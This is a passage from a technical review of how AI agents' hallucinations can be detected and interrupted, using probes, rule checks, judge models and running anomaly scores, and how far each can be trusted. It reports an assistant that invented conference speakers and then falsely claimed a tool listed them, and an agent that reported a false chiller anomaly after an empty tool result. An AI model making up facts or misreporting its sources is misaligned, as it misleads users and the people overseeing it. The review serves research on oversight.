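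Llama's running score also did much worse at the last sentence than over all sentences. Sentence position may explain some of this gap. Hallucinations become more common as the reasoning goes on, so a score that simply rose with every sentence would look informative when the researchers pooled all positions, but it would be useless for comparing last sentences with each other. Hathidara's step counter, which seemed to predict failure on household tasks, benefited from a similar effect.

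Early errors were the hardest to catch at a fixed threshold. The sentence score separated bad sentences from good ones better in the first third of Llama's reasoning (AUROC of about 0.89) than in the last third (0.82). Yet with the threshold at 0.5, the monitor caught only about a third of the early errors and more than 80% of the late ones, because most early errors scored below 0.5. A lower threshold at the start would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

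The running score is also slow to fall after the model corrects an error. In one example, the sentence score falls at once, but the running score stays high until the model has written several more sound sentences. A harness that relied on the running score might interrupt a model that had already fixed its mistake. Lu and colleagues studied only detection, so the effect of such interruptions is unknown.

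### Checking a tool call before it runs

For an agent, the best moment for a check is often just before a tool call, while the harness can still block it. Ordinary code can catch some errors at this point. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that rejects any call containing a tool or argument that isn't on a list of those available. But it can't detect when the agent confuses two tools that accept the same arguments, or gives a date in the wrong year.

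Probes might catch these subtler errors. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on 18 open-weight models and 750 single-turn requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each probe read the activations at the last token of the finished call. In most models that were reasonably good at using tools, the AUROC was above 0.80. It was about 0.06 higher in models with 70 billion parameters than in those with about 8 billion, and highest in the middle to late layers.

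Invented tools and arguments accounted for at most 0.4% of the large models' calls, while plausible but wrong values accounted for 4% to 6%. The probes also transferred to kinds of error absent from their training data. Many probes trained on three error types still had an AUROC above 0.75 when tested on three others.

The probes have a high false positive rate. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, those on large models had to flag about 34% of the correct ones, and those on the 8-billion-parameter models had to flag 50% to 60%. If a large model makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong, its probe would flag 90 of those and about 306 correct calls, so more than three in four alarms would be false. These estimates are rough because each large model made only about 20 to 35 wrong calls in the test set.

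*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 86% accuracy in detecting wrong calls to calculators and similar tools. The classifier reads the model's last layer at the tool's name, its arguments and the end of the call. The 86% was for GPT-OSS-20B, where a classifier that never raised an alarm would have been 76% accurate, and the classifier caught only 53% of the wrong calls. For Qwen-7B, it caught 62% of the wrong calls, but two-thirds of its alarms were false.

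Comparing three samples of the same call worked better than the classifier for GPT-OSS, catching 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms. The paper reports higher recall for the classifier, but that 86% figure averages over correct and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, the classifier beat sampling only for Qwen-7B. Sampling may do better here than it did on long answers because a calculator request usually has one correct call, while a sentence can continue in many valid ways. However, sampling requires generating each call several times, while the classifier needs only the original generation.

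Evidence from longer tasks is less encouraging. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested three small models on multi-step office, banking and travel tasks. Under normal conditions, the probe's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.70. Token entropy, the average spread of the next-token probabilities while the model writes a tool call, reached 0.72 to 0.80. None of the differences between the two methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also favoured entropy, because the probe used only activations from just before the call, which couldn't reflect the arguments the model then wrote.

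An agent can also fail by not calling a tool when it should. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict from the model's activations whether a call is needed, even when the agent doesn't act accordingly. The researchers used the probe's prediction to write the opening of the agent's response, which gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than prompting alone.

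### What entity probes miss, and who can use them

Obeso and colleagues describe false relations as the main gap in their method. A sentence can name a real scientist, academy and year and still be false because the academy never elected that scientist. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase as an error in these cases, so the probes had some relevant training, but such sentences contain no single invented name for the probes to detect.

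The chiller run has the same problem, because its final answer made a false claim about a real chiller. An entity probe learns from labels based on web searches, which don't cover what a tool has just returned. Procedural and scope errors, the majority in the AssetOpsBench records, may not involve an invented entity. Lu and colleagues' sentence scores cover more kinds of errors, but they come from written reasoning without tools.

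Every probe also needs access to a model's activations, which the usual interfaces to commercial models don't provide. A developer could pass a commercial model's text through an open model that has a probe, but this adds cost and delay, and the probes did worse on text from models larger than the ones they ran on. The provider could avoid these problems by running a probe inside its own model and sending customers the risk scores.

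## Can a monitor find the hallucinated step in an agent's record?

A monitor without access to a model's activations can still read everything the agent writes and everything its tools return. It can apply a rule that compares the agent's claims with the tool output, use a second language model to judge the record, or use a small trained network to predict what the next step should look like and flag departures. It can also use a map of earlier failures to identify which questions the agent tends to get wrong.

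Each of these can raise useful alarms, but none reliably identifies the step at fault. In one benchmark, language models read whole records of hallucinated runs, and the best model identified the responsible step about 40% of the time. Some of the stronger results come from judges that were given the expected answer, which a live monitor would not have.

### Checking names against tool output

Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes a hallucination that ordinary code could have caught. A developer at Sentry, which makes application-monitoring software, built an assistant to help people plan a conference visit. Anonymous visitors got a cheap open-weight model. When the developer asked it for some famous speakers, the harness sent the question to a path with only one data tool, getTracks, which returns the name, colour and description of each conference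 track but no speakers.

The assistant said that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage. It also named a founder of Stability AI who does not exist. When the developer asked where Altman's name came from, the assistant claimed that getTracks lists the speakers for every session. The record seemed to support this claim because it showed a call to the tool. The developer had to open the tool's output to see that the answer had no source.

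Sentry proposes checking whether each person named in the answer appears in the tool output or in the app's table of speakers. The check fails if any name is in neither. It requires no judge model or confidence threshold. The developer added it as an automated test, corrected the routing, tightened the prompt and kept the cheap model. A harness could also run it live, before the user sees the answer, because the check requires only the answer, the record and the table.

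A rule like this reliably catches only the mistake it describes. It would miss a real speaker's name attached to the wrong talk, or the false answer in the chiller run, since every name in that answer is real. A rule that stops the run whenever a tool returns an empty string would have caught the chiller failure.

Someone has to think of each rule, though, and the developer admits that nobody writes the speaker check until they have seen a model invent speakers. A more general precaution is to test the agent on questions whose answers have been deliberately left out of its data. This would have exposed the problem before release, whatever names the model made up.

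### A judge model on 225 industrial runs

A judge model can assess claims that no one has written a rule for. Badave and colleagues gave one the question, the expected answer, the agent's thoughts and its final response for each of their 225 industrial runs. The prompt defined the five types of hallucination and asked for a verdict, the types, the location and a short reason. Human reviewers labelled the same runs, and 224 have complete labels:

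| | Reviewer found a hallucination | Reviewer found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the run | 141 | 36 |
| Judge passed the run | 12 | 35 |

The judge caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated runs, a recall of 92.2%, and 79.7% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was 0.855, only slightly above the 0.812 for flagging every run. It wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 clean runs, so a harness that stopped every flagged run would have stopped about half of the clean runs.

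Results also varied greatly by type:

| Type | Runs the reviewers labelled | Of these, runs the judge gave the same label | Other runs the judge gave this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 95 | 78 (82%) | 26 |
| Factual | 65 | 50 (77%) | 24 |
| Scope | 49 | 33 (67%) | 9 |
| Logical | 21 | 4 (19%) | 6 |
| Referential | 17 | 3 (18%) | 7 |

The judge missed about four in five of the logical and referential errors, though it often flagged those runs for another error. Flagging the run may be enough for a harness that only stops runs, but one that gives the agent correction instructions also needs the right error type. The judge and the reviewers chose exactly the same types in only 82 of the 141 runs that both flagged.

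The reviewers noticed that the judge often mistook repetition for hallucination, and sometimes labelled a tool failure as a factual hallucination when the agent was only reporting the error. Such a judge might have flagged the chiller run even if the agent had reported the empty result.

The human labels are less independent than the main text suggests. It describes the reviewers as blind to the judge's verdict, but according to the appendix, each reviewer's file included the verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. Any reviewer who looked early may have leaned towards the judge's view, which would make the judge seem more accurate. The reported agreement, a Cohen's κ of 0.456 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compares the judge with a person, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree about the same run.

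Badave and colleagues also trained three smaller classifiers on the reviewers' labels. The best, which tested whether each step followed from the earlier ones, had an AUROC of 0.689. The one that read single steps reached 0.613, and the one that read the whole run reached 0.599. Their F1 scores were between 0.53 and 0.59, far below the 0.812 for flagging everything. The dataset had only 225 runs to divide between training and testing, so these results are weak evidence of what a larger dataset could achieve.

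Any monitor that reads an agent's thoughts also depends on those thoughts reflecting what the model is actually doing.

### Quality flags and the claim of real-time detection

In the same study, Badave and colleagues are more hopeful about "lightweight" signals. AssetOpsBench attaches five yes-or-no quality flags to each run, which show whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data, verified its result, used the other agents in the right order, and reasoned clearly with good justification. The absence of the clear-reasoning flag predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.908, well above the trained classifiers. Badave and colleagues conclude that monitors based on such flags are the most practical way to detect hallucinations in real time. They suggest a kill switch for when the flags for clear reasoning and verified results are both missing, since 97.1% of such runs contained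 a hallucination.

The abstract describes these signals as available while the agent is running, but according to the methods section, the framework produces each flag at the end of the run. A kill switch that relied on end-of-run flags would trigger too late to stop the agent.

Another problem is that at least three of the five signals appear to come from a language model that was given a description of the expected output. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, that reads this description along with the question and the agent's whole run, then scores task completion, data retrieval and result verification.

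Two of the five flags, clear reasoning (the strongest signal) and the order of the agents, are not among the judge's three scores. Badave and colleagues attribute all five flags to the AssetOpsBench framework but don't explain who or what sets these two. A judge model or a person probably set the clear-reasoning flag, because ordinary code can't easily decide whether reasoning is clear and justified.

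An answer key can make the judge's work much easier. One AssetOpsBench question asks for the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 in a particular week. According to the expected output, the chiller's power reading stayed at 0.0 from 20 to 25 April 2020, so the machine was not operating and there is too little data for a forecast. A judge with this answer can reject an invented forecast, whereas a live monitor would have to notice the zeros and infer that they rule out a forecast.

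The clarity flag's performance can also be calculated from the published rates. Of 213 runs, 158 lacked the flag, and 149 of those contained a hallucination, compared with five of the 55 runs that had the flag. Treating a missing flag as an alarm would give a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 15%, far better than the judge whose only task was to find hallucinations.

The flag and the hallucination label may correlate strongly because they measure nearly the same thing, which is whether the agent had grounds for what it wrote. Both assess a finished run, so their correlation doesn't mean that either assessment could have been made earlier.

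The analysis also left out 12 runs with missing flags, and the totals imply that all 12 were clean. Depending on which of them would have had the clarity flag, the AUROC for the full dataset could be from about 0.84 to 0.92. Even 0.84 is high, so the omission matters less than the timing. To test the real-time claim, someone would have to compute the signal at each step, without the expected answer, and measure how well it predicts hallucinations in new runs.

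### Finding the step responsible

A verdict on a whole run doesn't show which step the harness should go back to. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding the hallucinated step, built from 693 runs by seven kinds of agent. The runs average 7.6 steps, and 443 contain a hallucination.

In this benchmark, a run is hallucinated if it ends in a plausible but wrong answer. A step is at fault if replacing it with a correct version and redoing everything after it would produce the right answer. Where several steps qualify, the earliest is the responsible one:

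t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns the wrong answer into the right one

In one example, an agent's first step matches the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions. The agent later passes these regions to a Python tool, which calculates from the wrong inputs, so the final answer is wrong. The first step is responsible, although the error becomes visible only later.

AgentHallu's definition differs from the one in the industrial dataset. It counts an ordinary arithmetic mistake as a hallucination, but not an invented sensor reading if the agent happens to reach the right answer. The definition is also hard to apply literally because agents' behaviour varies by chance, so rerunning the task from a sound step might sometimes give the right answer too.

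The annotators worked mainly by reading. They had solutions written by language models that had been given the correct answer. They checked the models' suggestions about which step was at fault and traced each error back to its origin. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then gave 13 language models the question and the full record, without the correct answer. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs. GPT-5 named it in 32.7%, and the eight open models averaged 10.9%, not much better than the 8.7% from random guessing. Just deciding whether a run was hallucinated was also difficult. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, while a monitor that flagged every run would have been right 63.9%.

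The type of error made a large difference. These are the results for the five proprietary models:

| Type | Typical error | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A wrong inference or calculation | 54.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64.4% |
| Human interaction | A user's incorrect message misleads the agent | 47.9% | GPT-5 mini, 61.6% |
| Retrieval | A poor search query, or a summary that misrepresents the source | 34.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45.1% |
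| Planning | An invented fact or a misdirected subgoal | 26.9% | GPT-5, 31.3% |
| Tool use | A missing or unnecessary call, or a wrong argument | 11.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19.4% |

The 11.6% score on tool use is the average of the five models, although the abstract presents it as the best model's. GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below the 7.2% from random guessing.

The annotators agreed on the responsible step in 85.4% of runs from the tool-use domain, more than in any other domain, so vague labels probably don't explain why tool errors were so hard to find. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble checking the state of the environment from a series of actions and observations. A missing call may be especially hard to find because it leaves no faulty text behind. This weakness is serious for a live monitor, since tool calls are often steps the harness can't undo.

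The scores may understate how well models would do on ordinary runs. To make the benchmark difficult, the team removed every run on which four judge models fully agreed about the verdict and the responsible step. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the judges, so this removed many cases that those two models could solve. The newest model in the comparison dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

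One experiment comes close to live monitoring. The judge received the record one step at a time, decided after each step whether a hallucination had occurred, and stopped at the first one it found.

| Judge | Right step, full record | Right step, one step at a time | Tokens per run, full record | Tokens per run, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 42.7% | 7,426 | 25,454 |
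| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19.0% | 35.9% | 6,494 | 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 31.2% | 5,017 | 15,630 |

All three judges found the responsible step more often when they couldn't see the rest of the run. Their ability to tell hallucinated runs from sound ones hardly changed. A monitor therefore doesn't need to wait for the end of a run to find the error, and the later steps may even make the error harder to find. With the full record, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Even with the step-by-step method, GPT-5 chose the wrong step or none in more than half of the hallucinated runs.

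A harness can narrow the judge's task to a single action. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) freeze a run just before a point where agents often go wrong and have a model choose the next action. A judge then checks whether that action is faithful to the task instructions, the history and the current observation. In one case, an agent has to send two colleagues messages about their passwords. It tries to switch from its chat with Mike Chen to its chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails. The screen still shows Mike's chat, yet the agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mark's information to Mike.

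Freezing the run makes the test repeatable, because every model is put in exactly the same situation. It also gives the judge an advantage, since the team wrote a judge prompt for each of the benchmark's six kinds of risky situation, which include failed navigation, impossible goals and distracting pop-ups. A monitor in real use would not be told in advance which kind of situation it was checking.

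*MIRAGE-Bench* also reports that open and closed models differed less than expected in handling these situations. In AgentHallu, by contrast, the closed models were more than three times as accurate as the open ones at locating errors. If both results hold more widely, a developer who runs an agent on a cheap open model might still need a stronger model to monitor it.

### Predicting what the next step should look like

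A monitor can also learn what normal runs look like and flag departures from them, whereas a judge model can be used to diagnose the error. *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor, called MASC, for groups of agents that solve problems by exchanging messages. MASC is trained only on normal runs, so no one has to mark the faulty step in a failed run, although someone still has to establish which runs are normal.

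MASC turns each message, together with the role of the agent that wrote it, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A language model reads the embeddings of the question and all earlier messages. A small trained layer then turns the model's output into a prediction of the next message's embedding. Once the agent has written the real message, MASC compares the two. It also keeps a prototype, a learned embedding that represents a typical normal step. The anomaly score for step t is

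s(t) = α × ‖x̂_t − x_t‖² + β × (1 − cos(x̂_t, p))

Here x_t is the embedding of the agent's actual message, x̂_t is the prediction and p is the prototype. The constants α and β weight the two terms. The first term is large when the message is far from the prediction, and the second is large when the prediction is far from a typical step.

If the score exceeds a threshold, δ, the harness has an agent reconsider the message. The prompt warns that the message may be wrong but allows the agent to keep it. Any revision replaces the original before the next agent reads the history. The paper doesn't give a value for δ.

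Shen and colleagues added the prototype to help with errors in early steps, when there is little history to predict from. But the second part of the score doesn't contain x_t, so it would be the same whatever the agent wrote at step t. At the first step, it depends only on the user's question. The prototype can therefore help judge a particular message only indirectly, by pulling predictions towards typical steps during training. Removing the prototype still reduced accuracy in the team's tests.

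The team tested MASC on Who&When, a set of multi-agent runs in which people have marked the faulty step. One part comes from hand-built systems and the other from automatically generated ones. Each cell gives the AUROC, then how often the monitor picked the right step, all without access to the correct answer:

| Monitor | Hand-built systems | Generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, whole run at once | 0.47, 10.3% | 0.32, 9.5% |
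| GPT-4o mini, one step at a time | 0.51, 14.3% | 0.30, 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, binary search for the step | 0.52, 15.5% | 0.22, 6.9% |
| Trained classifier using BERT | 0.73, 13.8% | 0.67, 13.7% |
| Trained classifier using Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66, 19.0% | 0.65, 17.0% |
| MASC | 0.78, 20.8% | 0.76, 21.7% |

MASC had the best scores in both parts, but it picked the faulty step only about one time in five. This can happen even with a fairly good AUROC, because a run can contain many sound steps and the monitor chooses wrongly if any one of them scores higher than the faulty step.

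The judge's AUROC of 0.22 on the generated systems is suspicious because it is far worse than guessing. Reversing the scores would give 0.78, slightly better than MASC. A judge is unlikely to be wrong so consistently, so there may be a fault in how the team converted its verdicts into scores. MASC also did worse when it had the correct answer, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.70. The extra information should not have hurt, so these results may be quite sensitive to the form of the input or to chance.

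Shen and colleagues then added MASC to four arrangements of GPT-4o mini agents. Average accuracy across six sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics and programming rose by about 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the arrangement.

A further comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed only the detector that triggered the correction. Over three arrangements, MASC raised average accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%. The BERT classifier raised it by half a point, while the step-by-step judge and the Llama classifier each lowered it by about 0.9 points. Second chances at badly chosen steps made the results worse, so the gain from MASC probably doesn't come just from giving agents a second chance.

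These questions are short and have fixed answers, so they don't show how MASC would work on long tasks with tools. MASC is also designed to find unusual steps, which are not always the unsupported ones. In the chiller run, the false report of an anomaly looks just like a report based on a working detector's output, so its embedding might be close to the predicted one. An accurate message that the detector had returned nothing might be rarer in normal runs and score as more anomalous.

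### Mapping the questions an agent gets wrong

*Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called HalMit. Before an agent goes into use, HalMit searches for questions that make that agent hallucinate, and it later flags new questions that resemble them. The team builds a separate map of these questions for each agent and subject. In a preliminary test, semantic entropy, which measures how much an agent's sampled answers differ in meaning, varied so much between subjects that no single threshold would suit them all.

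To build the map, one model writes questions, the agent answers them, and GPT-4 judges whether each answer is hallucinated. A person reviews the verdict when GPT-4's confidence is below 60%. The system stores each failure and uses it to write further questions, which can be more specific, more general or on a related subject. For example, it might follow a question about whether humans landed on the moon in 1969 with one about the technology that made the landing possible.

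A small network chooses between these moves. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding moves that increase the agent's semantic entropy, so that the search favours questions the agent is unsure about. The search ends when more than 60% of the answers so far have been hallucinations.

HalMit turns each new question into an embedding and measures its cosine similarity to the stored failures. If more than three failures have a similarity above 0.8, HalMit takes a weighted average of the closest three and flags the question if its similarity to that average is also above 0.8.

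The second check can never change the result. HalMit scales every embedding to length 1, and the weighted average of three such embeddings has a length of at most 1. The average's similarity to the question is already above 0.8, and scaling the average back up to length 1 can only raise it. In effect, HalMit flags any question with more than three known failures close to it.

When too few stored failures are close to the new question, HalMit compares the semantic entropy of the agent's answers to that question with the entropy of the closest stored failure, and flags the question if its entropy is higher.

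The tests used single questions and answers from a medical collection and from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. These are the AUROC values for an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between several sampled answers:

| Subject | HalMit | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Inheritance | 0.90 | 0.85 |
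| New York City | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Modern history | 0.84 | 0.78 |

HalMit also had the higher AUROC with four other small models on medical treatment, scoring between 0.69 and 0.79. A similarity threshold of 0.8 gave the best accuracy in a test of values from 0.6 to 0.9, but that test used questions about inheritance, which is also one of the four subjects in the results.

The labels are a weaker point. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if its average score on two measures of word overlap with the reference answer was below 0.5. If the reference is "1898" and the agent answers "The five boroughs joined together in 1898", the year is right, but only one of the seven words matches, which gives a word-level F1 of 0.25. A correct answer in a full sentence could therefore count as a hallucination, and in some of its apparent successes HalMit may have detected long or unusual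 wording instead of an error.

HalMit's similarity check also doesn't use the agent's answer, so its result is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. The advantage is that it can raise an alarm before the agent takes its first step, when the harness could still pass the question to a stronger model. To check later steps, the map would have to cover situations that arise during a run as well as the questions that begin it, and the team did not test this. The question about Chiller 6 is probably harmless whenever the anomaly detector works, so a map of difficult questions would give no warning on the day the detector returned an empty string.

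## Does catching a hallucination mid-run beat catching it afterwards?

Catching a mistake mid-run can keep the agent from taking further steps based on it, and only a mid-run check can stop an irreversible action. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which trains monitors to warn of failure during a run, argues that late recognition wastes resources and lets errors spread to later actions. But a check on the finished work can use more evidence and needs to run only once.

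So far, the experiments don't clearly favour either timing. Interrupting a run often spoils work that would have succeeded, even when the monitor predicts failure well on recorded runs. The best repair results come from a harness that checks the answer just before delivering it and goes back to an earlier step if the check fails.

### What a live monitor can see

Badave and colleagues report, without giving figures, that their judge model found hallucinations more readily in later steps, and they suggest that the extra context helped. Liu and colleagues found that their judges located the faulty step more often when they couldn't see the rest of the run. These findings are compatible, because earlier steps give a judge something to check a step against, while later ones may only repeat the error and obscure its source.

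A live monitor may do better than the poor scores for locating errors afterwards suggest, because it only has to judge the newest step rather than trace a wrong answer back through a long chain. It can see everything up to that step but not later clues, such as a failed test, and some false premises look sound until a later result contradicts them.

The same experiment also comes closest to directly comparing one monitor used live and afterwards. Liu and colleagues scored the judges' verdicts by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound runs. Reading step by step instead of all at once changed GPT-5's score from 70.2 to 68.5, DeepSeek V3.1's from 52.1 to 51.1 and Qwen3-32B's from 51.8 to 52.2. Waiting until the end therefore barely improved the verdicts. But the judges read recorded runs, so a flag never changed what the agent did next, and the experiment can't show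 whether stopping the agent at a flag would have led to a better answer.

### How false alarms add up

A live monitor can raise a false alarm at every step, whereas a judge that reads the finished run can raise only one. If a monitor flags 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, it interrupts 1 − 0.95^50 = 92% of clean 50-step runs. To interrupt only 10% of them, it would have to flag no more than 1 − 0.9^(1/50) = 0.2% of sound steps. A 5% rate is realistic for a judge model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 5.2% of sound cases and caught only 54.8% of failures.

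In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. A judge that mistakes repetition for hallucination may flag one repetitive run many times and leave the others alone. If all 50 checks on a run always agreed, a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt 5% of clean runs, instead of the 92% expected from independent checks. The true figure usually lies in between, so a developer has to measure it on whole clean runs. But checks that agree on clean runs tend to agree on hallucinated ones too, so if the first check misses an error, the next 49 may not help much.

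A monitor can also let evidence build up before it interrupts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, treat each step as a small bet that the run needs help. A simple rule either fires or doesn't, for example when a tool call fails and the agent has made the same call before. The harness then updates a running score, which starts at 1:

E_t = E_(t−1) × exp(λX_t) ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

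X_t is 1 if the rule fires at step t and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the highest firing rate expected in a sound run, and λ sets the size of the bet. The harness intervenes when the score reaches 1/α.

If p₀ is 0.1, exp(λ) is 9 and α is 0.1, each firing multiplies the score by 5, each quiet step multiplies it by 0.56, and the harness intervenes when the score reaches 10. From a starting score of 1, one firing isn't enough, but two in a row take the score to 25. If the chance of a false firing never exceeds 10% at any step, regardless of what happened earlier in the run, the harness will interrupt at most 10% of sound runs, however long they are. A monitor that stopped the run at every firing would need a false-firing rate of 0.2% per step to match that limit over 50 steps. Chen and colleagues' own guarantee relies on the average rate over a run, which is a looser condition, but it also assumes that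 future runs resemble the ones they learned from.

In a test on a coding agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B, stopping the runs that the method flagged saved 34% of the tokens. The share of delivered patches that worked rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the monitor also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 29 failing runs and three of the 22 that would have succeeded. Losing three working patches to save a third of the tokens is worthwhile only if the developer can use those tokens for something better, such as second attempts.

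Building up evidence also delays the alarm. In the example above, ten quiet steps reduce the score to about 0.003, and the rule must then fire six times in a row to reach 10. Dubey uses a different running score, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). It adds up how surprising each step is, subtracts a fixed allowance, and never falls below zero, so a quiet start doesn't delay a later alarm. Dubey sets the alarm level from the highest score that each sound run reaches, so the limit on false alarms applies to whole runs rather than single steps.

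Neither score is well suited to catching a single false statement. Loops and gradual failures leave traces over many steps, but in the chiller run only one step separated the empty result from the false answer. Dubey also tried his monitor on 771 failed runs from another project, 61% of which ended within three steps of going wrong. With the alarm set to flag 5% of sound runs, it caught 4.8% of the failures, no better than random alarms. In one run where an agent made up a figure, the CUSUM score stayed flat because doing so hadn't changed how the agent behaved.

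### Runs rescued and runs spoiled

Even a correct prediction of failure helps only if the interruption leads to something better. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without interventions and counted the changes in both directions. If p is the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils, then

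change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d).

Their monitor was a small language model trained on steps from earlier runs to predict whether the run would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or carried out the action and added a warning. The team tried both responses with the monitor's raw scores and with recalibrated ones. Each cell below gives the success rate without interventions, then the range over these four versions.

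| Agent | HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (assistant tasks with web and tools) | ALFWorld (simulated household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, then 49.7–54.7% | 18.9%, then 8.9–14.5% | 5.8%, then 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, then 66.7–70.3% | 34.4%, then 23.3–31.1% | 14.7%, then 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, then 34.7–38.5% | 46.7%, then 12.2–16.7% | 16.1%, then 15.3–16.6% |

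Interventions never raised the success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA. They helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents failed most of the time. MiniMax did worst because repeated interruptions used up its steps. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

On one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen got 58 right and 42 wrong without interventions. Intervention corrected seven of the wrong answers but made 11 of the right ones wrong, so r was 17% and d was 19%. At those rates, intervention would raise accuracy only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time without it, but it failed only 42% of the time.

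In one of the spoiled runs, the agent had to find a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. It immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After the harness interrupted it three times, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling. Vasudev and colleagues found that every spoiled run on HotPotQA involved an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. They recommend banning interventions that early.

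They conclude that the main limit is how well an agent absorbs a correction, not how accurately the monitor predicts failure. But the monitor could also explain their results, because it was inaccurate in live use, whatever its AUROC on recorded steps. The harness intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions, so it must have done so on at least 36 of the 58 that Qwen would have got right. Intervening equally often at random steps gave 49.0% accuracy on HotPotQA, compared with 51.0% for the trained monitor. Run length may also have inflated the AUROC, as it did for Hathidara's step counter.

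Vasudev and colleagues also compared the highest accuracy that intervening mid-run and choosing afterwards could each achieve. If the harness undid actions only in runs that were going to fail, Qwen's accuracy on HotPotQA would rise from 57.0% to 64.7%. If it ran every question twice and always picked the better answer, accuracy would reach 68.0%. Choosing afterwards had the higher maximum for all three agents, by two to seven points.

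That comparison favours waiting, but it assumes a perfect judge and requires two full runs. In a small trial, a real monitor that had predicted failure mid-run picked the better of two runs in 7 of 11 cases for GLM but only 2 of 8 for Qwen. A second run also can't take back an email that the first one sent. The monitor predicted task failure of any kind, so results for a hallucination monitor might differ.

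Other kinds of intervention have done better. Zhang and colleagues' dual-process agent rescued 20 ALFWorld tasks and spoiled five. By the same formula, its interventions would raise the success rate whenever the agent fails more than about 13% of tasks, and their agent failed 36%. The break-even point therefore depends on the agent, the monitor and the response. A developer can estimate it by running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions, as Vasudev and colleagues suggest. But if the agent fails nearly all of them, the pilot will contain few successes for measuring d.

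A test limited to troubled runs can't measure d. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reports that live monitoring shortened a coding agent's runs and raised its success rate on 86 problems. The researchers kept only problems on which the agent's runs repeatedly showed faults such as going back and forth. The result shows that intervention can help such runs, but not how many sound runs the same monitor would spoil.

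### What each kind of monitor costs

Rules and simple statistics add the least delay. Dubey's monitor took about 0.2 milliseconds to score a step, and collecting the data for it took a median of 0.67 milliseconds. A simple check of whether a search result was on topic took two microseconds. Probes add a few milliseconds to an answer. These delays matter little when a model call takes seconds.

Judge models cost far more because every check is another model call, and they reread the record as it grows. If each step adds the same amount of text, a judge that rereads everything after each of 50 steps reads about 25 times as much as one that reads the finished record once. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the cost rose less than threefold on average because the runs were short and the judge stopped at its first flag.

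Repeated sampling multiplies the agent's own work. Obeso and colleagues' version of semantic entropy, for example, took ten samples for every name or date. A harness can draw the samples in parallel, which keeps the delay close to that of one sample, but the model still has to generate all ten.

A developer can combine a lightweight monitor with a more compute-intensive judge by calling the judge only when the lightweight monitor flags a possible problem. In Dubey's simulation, this used about 6% of the calls needed to run the judge at every step, but it kept only 43% of the detections. The two monitors have different strengths. In tests on real agents, the judge caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted tool results. The lightweight monitor caught all the cases with corrupted tool results.

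### Choosing a response

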